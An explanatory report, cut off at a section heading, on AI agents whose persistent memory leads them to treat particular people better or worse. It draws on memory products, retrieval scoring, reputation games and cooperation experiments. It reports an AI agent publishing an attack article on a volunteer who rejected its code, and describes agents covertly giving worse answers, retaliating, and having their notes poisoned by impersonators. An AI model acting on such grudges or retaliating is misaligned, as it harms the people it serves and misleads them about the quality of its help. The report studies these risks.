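# AI agents with persistent memory and their lasting stances toward particular people

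## AI agents that remember people, and what a lasting stance is

Some AI agents keep notes on the people they deal with and read them again in later conversations. Suppose a person is rude to such an agent in March, in an argument over a bill. After the conversation, the software saves a short summary under the person's name, "hostile, disputes charges, keep replies brief." In June the same person asks a polite question about something else. The software gives the model the summary along with the question, and the person, without knowing why, gets a shorter and less useful answer than a stranger would have.

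The case is invented, but it requires only technology that companies already sell in late 2026. Experiments are needed to show whether a stored note makes an agent treat someone worse, and if so, by how much and for how long.

### What carries over from one session to the next

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting what comes next, and then they freeze the weights. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These probabilities depend only on the weights and the context window, which is the text the model can read at one time. When a session closes, the window empties and the weights are unchanged, so a model without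 stored memory starts the next session with no record of what anyone wrote in the last one.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act over many steps, such as sending messages, editing files or publishing text. Like a bare model, an agent may keep no memory between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls this the episodic design, in which the agent receives a task, calls its tools, finishes and resets. The survey points out that this design is convenient for safety, because the designer only has to check whether the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. An agent built this way treats customers the same whether they were rude or kind last week.

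Persistent memory, which is information an agent stores outside a single conversation and reads again in later ones, changes this. Systems differ a good deal in how they write and find their records, but they typically put some stored text back into the context window, where a note from March and a message from a minute ago are both just text. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the search step retrieves it more strongly and nothing marks it as out of date. In the invented case, the fresh evidence is a polite question, which could be overridden by one line about a bad afternoon in March.

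### Products that keep records of people

ChatGPT has the widest reach. OpenAI gave it memory in April 2024, at first as a list of notes that depended on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles the notes itself, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* announces a more capable version for 2026. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected accounts such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. An inbox contains information about many people, so the notes may not be only about the account's owner. Even a user's preferences can involve someone else, as in one of OpenAI's examples of an instruction worth remembering, "don't bring up Stan again".

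In early December 2026, OpenAI said more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The weekly figure is an upper limit on the number of people with ChatGPT memory, since users can turn it off and the controls vary by plan. OpenAI writes of applying memory to "hundreds of millions of users" over several years.

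A chatbot with a poor opinion of someone can do little more than answer badly, but an agent can also act. Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched inside ChatGPT in September 2026, browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They also take on continuing responsibilities and "learn what matters to you" (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). On December 2 OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Only some of the 100 million paying users have a plan that includes dots, and fewer will have set up a dot.

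Meta introduced its rival agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, describing it in *Introducing Muse* (2026) as a "secure, private personal AI agent". It can order groceries or call customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Many more people could appear in its memory than use it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that all 3.9 billion Meta users could contribute to what Muse stores about its users' friends, family and contacts. A ChatGPT user can open a summary of what the system has stored and correct it, but someone who has only emailed that user cannot.

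Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have memory too. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). People also run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own machines. OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files that the owner can open and edit. No central company can count how many of these self-run agents are in use.

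The best evidence so far on what these notes contain comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), which analysed chat histories that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained under European data-protection law and then donated. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries. Users had asked for only 84 of them, about 4%, and ChatGPT had made the rest without a request. The researchers identified requests by looking for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently. About half of the entries (52%) had psychological content, meaning they described what the user wanted, believed or felt. One example recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. Another language model did most of this labelling, so the percentages are approximate, and the entries come from the older system of saved notes. None of the psychological categories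 was rudeness or trustworthiness. The study therefore shows that a widely used product writes down characterisations of people without being asked, but it doesn't show how often the product records that someone behaved badly.

Developers have a large influence on what an agent stores about a person. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, compared the code of open-source assistants with that of AI companions, which are agents meant as friends or partners. The two use much the same machinery, but the companions more often stored the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship, and turned a user's refusals into entries in the relationship record. The assistants used memory to keep track of tasks. The researchers read the code without running it, so their findings show what these systems are set up to store, but not how they use it.

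### What counts as a stance

A stance is an agent's lasting tendency to treat one identified person better or worse than others because of stored information. Remembering that someone is vegetarian is ordinary personalisation, because it changes the answers they get without making them better or worse. An agent that turns curt during an argument but is back to normal in the next session has no stance, because the change didn't last. A model that gives poorer answers to people who write in a certain dialect has a possibly serious bias, but this isn't a stance because it comes from training and affects a whole group.

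The definition also suggests a test, which is to send an agent the same request many times, half with the person's record in the context window and half with a stranger's, and compare the treatment. Many runs are needed because a model's output varies, so a single cold reply isn't evidence of a stance. A grudge is a negative stance that outlasts the conduct that caused it. Stances can also be favourable, and an agent that waives checks for someone it has dealt with before may be more dangerous than one that is curt because of a grudge.

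A negative stance can produce quite different kinds of behaviour. Suppose an agent handles a small firm's invoices and has a record of a supplier who once sent an inflated bill. The supplier now asks for early payment. The agent might process the request but ask for the delivery note and get its owner's approval first, which is caution. It might turn the request down, which is refusal. It might stop dealing with the supplier where it has the choice, leaving the email unanswered or giving the next order to somebody else, which is avoidance. Or it might post a damaging review of the supplier because of the old bill, which is retaliation, meaning action that harms a person because of what that person did earlier. In a real case from February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking a volunteer who had turned down its code for matplotlib, a widely used plotting library.

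Caution is often sensible, and an agent that paid the supplier's next bill without checking it would be doing its job badly. Refusal and avoidance are more debatable, but they usually leave the person no worse off than if they had never dealt with the agent, whereas retaliation leaves them worse off. This comparison works well for a supplier with other customers but badly for someone who has nowhere else to go. If the agent decides refunds or benefit claims, a refusal deprives the person of something they were owed, which makes refusing harder to distinguish from harming.

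In the invented case from March and June, the agent gave a worse answer and presented it as a normal one, which is neither a refusal nor an attack. Someone who is openly refused can at least look for help elsewhere, but someone given a worse answer without knowing it may rely on it. If they are harmed as a result, and the answer was worse because of the old record, the agent's behavior is closer to retaliation than to refusal. It is also much harder to spot than a hostile article.

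None of this depends on whether agents have feelings. A stored note about a hostile customer can lead a model to give that customer a worse answer even if the model experiences nothing. The word "grudge" describes behaviour here, as it does when applied to crows. People's impressions of an agent are also poor evidence of whether it has feelings. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions, and found that participants who had set up the timers that woke their agents still experienced what the agents did next as the agents' own choice. The researchers treat this as a fact about how people interpret agents and make no claim about consciousness.

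### Cooperation, defection and reciprocity

Much of the research on how one party treats another over time uses a very small game, the donation game. Each of two players decides whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper an amount *c* and gives the other player a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. To help is to cooperate; to withhold help is to defect. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

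| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **You defect** | *b* | 0 |

If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each player gets 2 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. But whatever the other player does, you score 1 more by defecting (3 instead of 2 if they cooperate, 0 instead of −1 if they defect). Two players who meet once and care only about their own score will therefore both defect, and each will get 0 instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating.

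Memory can make cooperation worthwhile by allowing direct reciprocity, which means treating someone according to how they treated you. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then never again, defecting earns *b* once, while cooperating earns *b* − *c* in every round. Cooperating therefore earns more overall as long as the chance of another round is greater than *c*/*b*, or one in three with these numbers.

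Indirect reciprocity means treating someone according to how they treated others. It only works if players can learn about dealings they had no part in, either by watching or through gossip. Gossip here means a report that judges someone's conduct, told to someone who did not witness it.

The game fits AI agents imperfectly. An agent has no obvious costs of its own, so *c* has to stand for its owner's money, computing time, or points that an experimenter hands out. The game also has no move for retaliation. A player who defects withholds a benefit, much like refusing, but takes nothing away from the other player. Representing an attack requires a third move, in which a player gives up something to make the other lose something. Results about defection therefore do not automatically apply to agents that retaliate.

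### Why birds and reputation models come into it

Experiments on AI agents with memory are recent, mostly short, and usually involve only a few agents. Evidence about what happens when many individuals remember particular others and report on them over years therefore has to come from elsewhere. One source is research on crows, which scold people wearing a mask that researchers once wore to trap crows. Some of the crows that join in never saw the trapping. Another source is mathematical models of reputation, in which each member of a population follows an assessment norm, a rule for which actions earn a good or bad reputation, and the modeller works out who ends up helping whom.

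Neither crows nor reputation models show how ChatGPT works. A young crow has to learn which faces are dangerous by being present when other crows scold them, whereas one agent can instantly give another an exact copy of its whole file on a person, including any mistakes. Thousands of agents may also run on the same underlying model, so if one misreads a note, the others are likely to misread it in the same way. Many reputation models reduce a person's standing to a single mark, good or bad, with no room for a note that, say, a bill was later corrected.

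## How an agent writes, files and recalls a record of a person

In the invented billing case, a one-line record from March made an answer worse in June. For that to happen, the software had to select the argument as worth keeping, summarise it in a sentence, file the sentence under the person's name, retrieve it when the name came up, and give it to the model. At any of these steps, a single argument can become a lasting judgement of the person. A language model usually carries out much of this process, and often nobody checks its work. In their account of how agents handle stored information, Ding and colleagues include a validation step between writing a record and organising it, and they call this step "the missing gate".

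### Selecting and summarising

Some systems save nearly everything. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source memory system from MemVerge that stores every turn of a conversation, along with the time, the session and the source of the message. ChatGPT is much more selective. Dash and colleagues looked at 1,058 conversations in which ChatGPT had saved something, and found that about one user message in eleven had led to a memory. Most of the saved information was fairly durable. Of the entries with psychological content, 73% recorded something the user wanted and only 14% an emotion, which fits OpenAI's stated preference for details that stay useful.

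That preference ought to help someone who loses their temper once, because anger passes. But it also affects the wording. A model told to save lasting facts can turn an event into one by leaving out the date and the reason. "Was angry on 4 March about a double charge" describes a passing state and might not be saved, whereas "hostile, disputes charges" looks like a lasting fact about a customer.

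Details also go missing later, when software merges many records into fewer. Ding and colleagues warn that merging can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, yet leave a summary that scores well on recall tests. *Memory Contagion* (2026), a study of how an evaluator's bias carries over into later tasks through stored memories, cites recent work in which a language model produced faulty memories even when the experiences it merged were useful.

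Wang and colleagues argue that systems which call a model on every message become less accurate as small errors accumulate. They have a product to promote, but their alternative is sensible. MemMachine keeps the original wording, links every indexed sentence to the turn it came from, and returns a matching turn with the one before it and the two after. A search that matches "this is robbery" would therefore probably also return the mention of the double charge. MemMachine's published scores measure how well it answers questions about past conversations, but not whether an agent treats the people in them fairly. The system also builds a profile of each user, which can include "behavioral patterns", so it still makes summary judgements as well as keeping transcripts.

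### What a person said and what the system concluded

"Disputes charges" reports something the customer did. "Hostile" is a conclusion, and the customer may never have had a chance to deny it.

Developers choose whether their software stores the model's conclusions about a person. In the open-source code that Feng and colleagues read, an assistant called GAIA accepts the user's statements as evidence but not its own, so that the model's guesses aren't stored as facts about the person. Miru, a companion app, stores the impressions that the model forms from the dialogue. Another companion, Psycheros, prompts a model to keep moments for their emotional tone and significance to the relationship, and a quarrel would presumably rank high on both. Companions and assistants overlap in what they record. The companion N.E.K.O records the user's corrections, while Letta Code, whose documentation presents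 it as both assistant and companion, has a default template that includes questions about the person's motivations and frustrations.

Miru can infer a user's feelings without any event. The prompt has the model treat a quiet user as possibly holding back, and a long-absent one as possibly having grown distant. If the app is running, it also keeps adjusting its estimate of the user's mood the longer they are gone. A user who spends a week in hospital could come back to a companion that has recorded them as distant. When there is an event, the model may still have to guess what it meant. Leon, an assistant, makes fewer suggestions of a kind that the user has refused, but a model first judges whether the reply was a refusal, and "maybe later" could be read as a refusal or a postponement. The user sees none of this in the conversation. A familiar reply may rest on what they wrote, on what the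 system inferred, or on something the system itself wrote earlier.

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a well-known method for turning events into conclusions. It put 25 characters, each run by a language model, in a small simulated town and logged everything each one perceived. The model rated every new entry from 1 to 10 for importance. When the ratings of recent entries added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software started a process called reflection. It showed the model the 100 latest entries and asked for the three most salient questions the model could answer from them. It then searched the log for entries relevant to each question and asked the model for insights, with the numbers of the entries that supported them. The software added these insights to the same log, where later reflections could build on them.

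Reflection could change whom a character preferred. In the paper's example, a student named Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with. Without reflection he picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. With reflection he picked Maria. Nothing new had happened between Klaus and either of them; his choice changed because the log now held the conclusions that he was passionate about research and that Maria worked hard at hers.

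The same mechanism could turn two sharp exchanges into a conclusion that someone is hostile, and searches would then return that conclusion as a separate entry. The entry would at least point to its evidence, so someone could check it, which isn't possible with the note in the billing case.

### How often the conclusions are wrong

ChatGPT's saved memories are fairly faithful to what users wrote. Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare each entry with the user's whole history. It rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One weakly supported entry was "User likes Nirvana", when the user had only asked for bands like Nirvana. Some of the low ratings may be too low, because users had uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

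Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, got a much worse result from a different kind of test. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 people, most of them invented, typically the person's job and a hobby or two. The models then had to write a dating profile, a weekend itinerary and a letter of recommendation for the person, choose them a birthday present, describe their apartment, and identify what stressed them most. A separate model sorted the 143,616 resulting claims. Claims that restated the facts or went one common-sense step beyond them counted as acceptable, while stereotypes and inventions counted as over-inference. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were over-inferences, with an average of 41.6%, and inventions outnumbered stereotypes by about three to one. A human annotator who sorted 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels agreed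 with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable.

The task probably explains most of the gap between 9% and 42%. Describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires making things up, and over-inference reached 59% on imaginative tasks like that one, against 27% on concrete ones like choosing a present. ChatGPT's memories came from real conversations in which users had supplied much more material. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a stored profile is unfounded, but it is a good reason to keep a model's own writing out of its memory, as GAIA does. If an assistant drafts someone's dating profile and the software then saves facts from that conversation, it can store details the assistant invented about the person's apartment along with their real job.

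Sun and colleagues had each model audit what it had written, a check that could help a model remove its own guesses before saving them. Within a single model, this worked moderately well. Given one over-inferred claim and one acceptable one, the audit ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. But the audits were misleading for comparing models. Models whose audits flagged the least over-inference tended to have the most according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. That correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 12 models, and its confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06.

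Sun and colleagues also ran a pilot with just two people and eight rounds of conversation to see what happens when inferences pile up in memory. Nine of the 12 models kept adding inferred attributes at a steady rate, roughly 5 to 15 a round, and the five that accumulated fastest removed 5% or less of the earlier ones. The low removal rate may be due more to the prompt than to the models, because the prompt told them to preserve earlier attributes. But a developer could easily write the same prompt, since a memory system that keeps losing information isn't much use.

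People notice when an AI gives them a fixed label. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users of AI companions about times when the AI had remembered something, forgotten it or brought it up unasked. One user said that the AI treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. This user also said that explicit corrections could help. Another complained that the AI still thought they were "very guarded" even when they expressed themselves openly. A third, who often confided in their companion, objected to its conclusion that they wanted listening more than guidance: "I do not need him to be a listener." Eight interviews can't show how common such complaints are, and these labels were mild. But if an AI can keep treating a user as guarded when they are being open, it might also keep treating a user as hostile after a good deal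 of politeness.

### Filing the record under a person

The agent also needs to recognise that the person in June is the person from March. It usually relies on the account, which is fairly good evidence of who owns the login but poor evidence of who is typing. Suppose a couple share a login for their energy supplier, and one of them shouted at the agent in March. The other asks the polite question in June and gets the curt reply. MemMachine labels each message as coming from the user, the agent or the system, which wouldn't distinguish two people sharing a login.

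An agent that reads its owner's email has only a name and an address for most people, with no user account. Names identify people less reliably than accounts because people share them. If a small firm deals with two David Chens and its agent searches its notes by name, the agent can add one man's unpaid invoice to the other's record. The mix-up may be hard to spot afterwards, because a model that summarises the combined file could wrongly describe both men as one unreliable customer who pays promptly in some months and not at all in others.

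People can also deliberately use someone else's name, opening a message with "this is Anna from accounts" in the hope of getting the treatment Anna gets. Someone who dislikes Anna could send abuse under her name so that the agent's next note about her is a bad one. An agent can guard against both by recording how it identified the writer, whether from a login, a verified address or just a signature, and by giving little weight to notes that rest on a signature alone.

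An agent can recognize a person by writing style or face without knowing their name, but these only show degrees of resemblance, so somebody has to choose how close counts as a match. False matches increase with the number of people on file. If a face-matching program wrongly matches a stranger to one in every thousand stored faces, a store of 5,000 faces will produce about five false matches per stranger. Crows make a similar mistake when they scold anyone wearing the trapper's mask.

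There is little published evidence on how often AI agents make these errors. In the closest case from interviews by Guo and colleagues, a user reported that their academic details had turned up in materials the AI was preparing about somebody else. Ding and colleagues warn more generally that private memory can leak from one user to another when software doesn't enforce limits on whom a record may be used for. Such errors are likely to be harder to correct than an unfair summary, because a customer who argued about a bill can guess why the agent is short with them, while David Chen has no reason to suspect that another David Chen exists.

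### When a bad name costs nothing to drop

Someone whose name has a bad record may want a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what happens when new names are free. Their model is the donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, repeated forever among many players. Each round pairs the players at random, after which a fraction α leave for good and newcomers replace them. Every player can look up everything done under any name.

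When names are permanent, full cooperation can last. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the previous round, and they defect against anyone who broke them. If you defect against a partner who cooperates, you get 2 instead of 1. In the next round your partner defects, and you have to cooperate to get back into good standing, so you get −1 instead of 1. You only take that loss of 2 if you are still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. Defecting therefore has no expected gain as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, which means no more than half the players leave each round.

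If new names are free, you can avoid the loss. You defect, register again, meet someone who cooperates with newcomers, and gain another 2. To prevent this, a new name has to be about as bad as a disgraced one. Established players therefore treat newcomers badly for a while and newcomers accept it, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. A newcomer who cooperates while an established player defects gets −1, the same as an offender would have got under the old name. Changing names then gains nothing, but honest newcomers take the loss too.

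Some arrangements are kinder to newcomers, but they are fragile. For example, everyone could cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, until anyone defects, and then defect for ever. In theory this threat is enough to prevent defection, but in practice one mistaken click, or one player who enjoys wrecking things, would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that once a small share of moves are mistakes or malicious, no equilibrium does substantially better than making newcomers pay dues. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.) They give the example of an online support group for parents of premature babies. Someone who claimed to be 15 deceived the group for months. Members then agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

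An agent that files its notes by account faces the same problem wherever accounts are free. Someone who cheats it will expect a bad record and can open a new account, while someone who lost their temper once probably doesn't know the record exists and so keeps using the old account. If the agent's owner reacts by distrusting all new accounts, honest strangers get worse treatment too. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes histories are public and accurate, while an agent's notes are often private and sometimes wrong.

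Friedman and Resnick considered two remedies. One is an entry fee, which makes new names costly but keeps out people who would gain only a little from joining. The other is a certificate provider that issues each person only one pseudonym per community, with no link to their real name. This would protect people's privacy while preventing them from escaping a bad record by changing names. It would also tie people to mistaken records, so agents that relied on such identifiers would need a reliable way to correct what they had written.

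### Recalling the record

By June the agent may have thousands of entries, and the software has to choose which ones to show the model. *Generative Agents* introduced a simple way to rank them:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by 0.995 for each hour of the simulated town's time since it last retrieved the entry, so recency halves about every six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives once, when the entry is written. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to whatever the agent is dealing with now. To compute it, the software has a model turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the directions of the two lists. The software then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up. The formula allows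 different weights, but in the paper they are all 1.

Suppose someone insulted the agent 30 days ago and had a friendly chat with it yesterday. Suppose also that the agent's log is varied enough that rescaling barely changes the numbers here. All of them are invented except the recency.

| | Insult, 30 days ago | Friendly chat, yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.995^720 ≈ 0.03 | 0.995^24 ≈ 0.89 |
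| Importance | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Relevance | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **1.73** | **1.59** |

The insult scores higher even though its recency score is almost zero. More chats of the same kind wouldn't change that, because the insult's importance and relevance add up to 1.70 however old it gets, and a chat that ended a second ago can score at most 1.00 + 0.3 + 0.4, which is also 1.70.

Retrieving the insult also resets its recency to 1, which brings the total back to 2.70. A day later the total is still 2.59. The figure of 0.03 is therefore right only if the software hasn't retrieved the insult during the 30 days. An old grievance that comes up once is more likely to come up again, whether or not the person has done anything since.

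The other two terms, importance and relevance, can also favour old quarrels. The prompt for the importance rating puts brushing teeth at the bottom of the scale and a break-up or a college acceptance at the top, so the rating measures emotional weight, and an insult has more of that than small talk. The rating stays the same even if the customer later turns out to have been right about the bill. As for relevance, when one character notices another, the software searches the log with a question about their relationship, which will tend to retrieve entries about how they get on ahead of entries about what they were discussing.

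The software takes the top-ranked entries that fit in the context window, so the ranking matters less when there is more room. If both the insult and the chat fit, the model receives both. The 2023 characters ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had little room. Context windows have grown a great deal since, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scoring scheme. Some designs give even more weight to strong emotion. In Ombre Brain, a memory component that Feng and colleagues examined, memories fade into an archive unless they are important, emotionally intense or frequently recalled. Such a system could archive a detail the user cared about and keep a moment they would rather forget.

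### Giving bad memories extra weight

The original formula doesn't account for whether a memory is good or bad, so criticism and praise get the same score if they are equally recent, important and relevant. People, however, tend to remember insults for longer than compliments. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), includes an experiment that builds this asymmetry into an agent through a mechanism called NEVER (Negative Emotional Valence Enhances Recapitulation).

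The experiment takes place in a simulated café with three characters. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with matching personalities. Their manager, Bernard, is moody and sometimes confrontational, so that both have something unpleasant to remember. Maeve has the ordinary memory. For Dolores, a model also rates how emotional each new memory is from 0 to 1. The software multiplies the rating by 1.5 if the emotion is negative, then adds it to the score as a fourth term. In the earlier example, if the insult and the friendly chat were both rated 0.6 for emotion, the insult would gain 0.9 and the chat 0.6. The totals would become 2.63 and 2.19, and the insult's lead would grow from 0.14 to 0.44.

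The chapter states that weighting memories this way can measurably shift an agent's behaviour over time, including its emotional tone and its decisions, but it gives no figures. The exercise is meant for students to run themselves, and a single run would be weak evidence because it compares just one agent with the bias and one without. A difference between Dolores and Maeve might come from the formula, or from which of them Bernard happened to treat worse that day. Many runs, with the two swapping roles, would separate these explanations. The chapter is also inconsistent about the mechanism, describing the fourth term in one place and, in another, higher importance ratings for negative memories when the agent writes them down. The second version would have a larger effect, because importance also counts towards the threshold of 150, so a series of bad experiences would trigger reflections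 sooner and produce more general conclusions about Bernard.

*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of a related idea, in which simulated characters had a running emotional state linked to memory. Over thousands of interactions, the characters' emotions became more continuous. The effects depended on the underlying model, and believability rose for more capable models but could fall for smaller ones. The characters could also become slightly less inclined to follow social norms, but the test doesn't show that they held grudges.

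### Reading the record

Once the note is in the context window, its effect depends on the model. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much slanted memories worsened agents' tool use as the share of slanted to neutral memories varied. In 21 scenarios where the slant was towards speed and impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of degraded responses was 88% when a quarter of the memories were slanted and 89% when all of them were. GPT-5.4's rate rose gradually, reaching 31% when all the memories were slanted.

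If stored remarks about a person work the same way, for some models one bad note among several harmless ones could do about as much damage as a whole file of bad notes, and a long record of ordinary dealings wouldn't lessen the harm. However, the experiment studied hurried work, not the treatment of individuals, and it used only five responses per scenario for each setting.

Developers can prompt the model to check each remembered item before using it. Reconsider, a prompt by Guo and colleagues, has the model ask whose information it is, whether it still holds, whether its use is allowed, whether it adds anything, and why it should come up now. The prompt also tells the model not to stretch a memory beyond what it supports, because "one bad night does not define a personality". On 80 scenarios and five models, two judge models preferred replies written with Reconsider to replies written with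 a short basic prompt, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. Much of that preference may have come from the prompt's general advice on good conversation. On two of the models, Guo and colleagues also compared Reconsider with a version that kept this advice but dropped the rules about memory, and the margins shrank to about 6 and 8 points. All the judges were language models, so users might rate the replies differently.

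Reconsider also leaves every item in the context window, including those it instructs the model to ignore. Guo and colleagues point out that reliably excluding an item would require a separate step to remove it before the model starts to write. Without that step, the model in June still has the word "hostile" in its context, along with an instruction to ignore it.

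## How a long history of dealings changes an agent's willingness to cooperate

An agent that reads a customer's record might hold one bad interaction against them indefinitely, or weigh it against fifty uneventful ones. Most research on this uses repeated games, in which the record is a list of past moves and the researchers choose how much of it the model sees. Such a list is very different from a note that calls a customer "hostile", but in a game researchers can calculate how forgiving a player should be and compare the model's behavior with that.

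### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for repeated games. A player using it cooperates in the first round, then copies the partner's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Two players who use it will keep cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake.

Suppose Ann and Ben play the donation game this way, and Ann defects by accident in round 5.

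| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **Ben** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

Ben copies the mistake in round 6, while Ann cooperates because she is copying his move from round 5. She then copies his retaliation in round 7. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each was earning 2 a round before the mistake. Now each alternates between 3 and −1, which averages 1.

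Only another mistake can end the alternation, and it is as likely to leave both players defecting as cooperating. If mistakes are rare and equally likely at every move, the pair will spend a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, so half of all moves will be defections. Making mistakes rarer doesn't reduce that share, because it lengthens the bad phases as well as the good ones.

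### How much forgiveness a player can afford

The usual remedy is generous tit-for-tat, in which a player always cooperates after the partner has cooperated and still cooperates with some probability *q* after a defection. If *q* is too low, the players keep retaliating against each other for a long time, and if it is too high, the partner can defect every time and rarely be punished.

To find the limit, suppose your partner plays generous tit-for-tat. Cooperating now costs you *c*. It also raises the chance that your partner cooperates in the next round from *q* to 1, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*) to you. Your partner looks only at your last move, so your choice now has no effect after that. Defecting therefore gains you nothing as long as

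*b*(1 − *q*) ≥ *c*, which means *q* ≤ 1 − *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the limit is two thirds, so a player can let two defections in three go unpunished and still give a selfish partner no reason to defect. If the game might end after any round, the limit is slightly lower, because the punishment might never come. With a 90% chance of another round, the limit is 1 − 1/(0.9 × 3), or about 63%.

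Feuds end quickly when both players forgive two thirds of the time. One mistake then leads to an average of 0.5 retaliations before they are cooperating again, compared with nine when they forgive one time in ten.

Generous tit-for-tat uses only the last move, whereas an agent with a long record can try to infer what kind of partner it has. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) derives a rule for doing this, assuming that the partner is either a cooperator who sometimes defects by mistake or a defector who sometimes cooperates by mistake. If the agent initially considers these equally likely, it should forgive as long as fewer than half the recorded moves are defections. It should therefore forgive 39 defections in 80 rounds, but not one in two. The rule is too lenient towards someone who deliberately cheats every third time, since it doesn't account for such partners. Still,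 it makes sense for a single bad round to matter less as the record grows, as it does under this rule.

By this reasoning, more memory ought to help cooperation. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, which uses an evolutionary model of the donation game, also found more cooperation when memory was perfect, although the players remembered their payoffs, not who had wronged them.

### The Memory Curse

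In *The Memory Curse* (May 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues reported the opposite for many language models. They took seven models with public weights and had copies of each play one another for up to 500 rounds. They told each agent that another round was 99% likely and that it should maximise its long-run total. They varied how many past rounds the agent could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

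There were four games. The prisoner's dilemma gave each player 200 points if both cooperated and 100 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 300 and the cooperator got 0. This is equivalent to the donation game with *b* = 200 and *c* = 100, plus 100 points for each player, so a player could safely forgive about half of all defections. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Cooperating in this game means naming 5.

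These are some of the cooperation rates:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

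Liu and colleagues found that cooperation was low in most settings when agents saw no history, as one would expect when nobody can reciprocate. Showing them one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation sharply. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation then fell as the history window grew. The researchers call these combinations cursed and the other ten immune.

Their explanation resembles the story of Ann and Ben. Every so often a model defects for no good reason, and its partner retaliates. A two-round window soon drops both moves, so the agents forget the quarrel even if they would not have forgiven it. An 80-round window keeps the quarrel in the prompt for 80 rounds, along with every retaliation that followed. Each agent reads a history full of defections, predicts more, and defects, which adds another defection to the history its partner reads.

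### What makes cooperation fall

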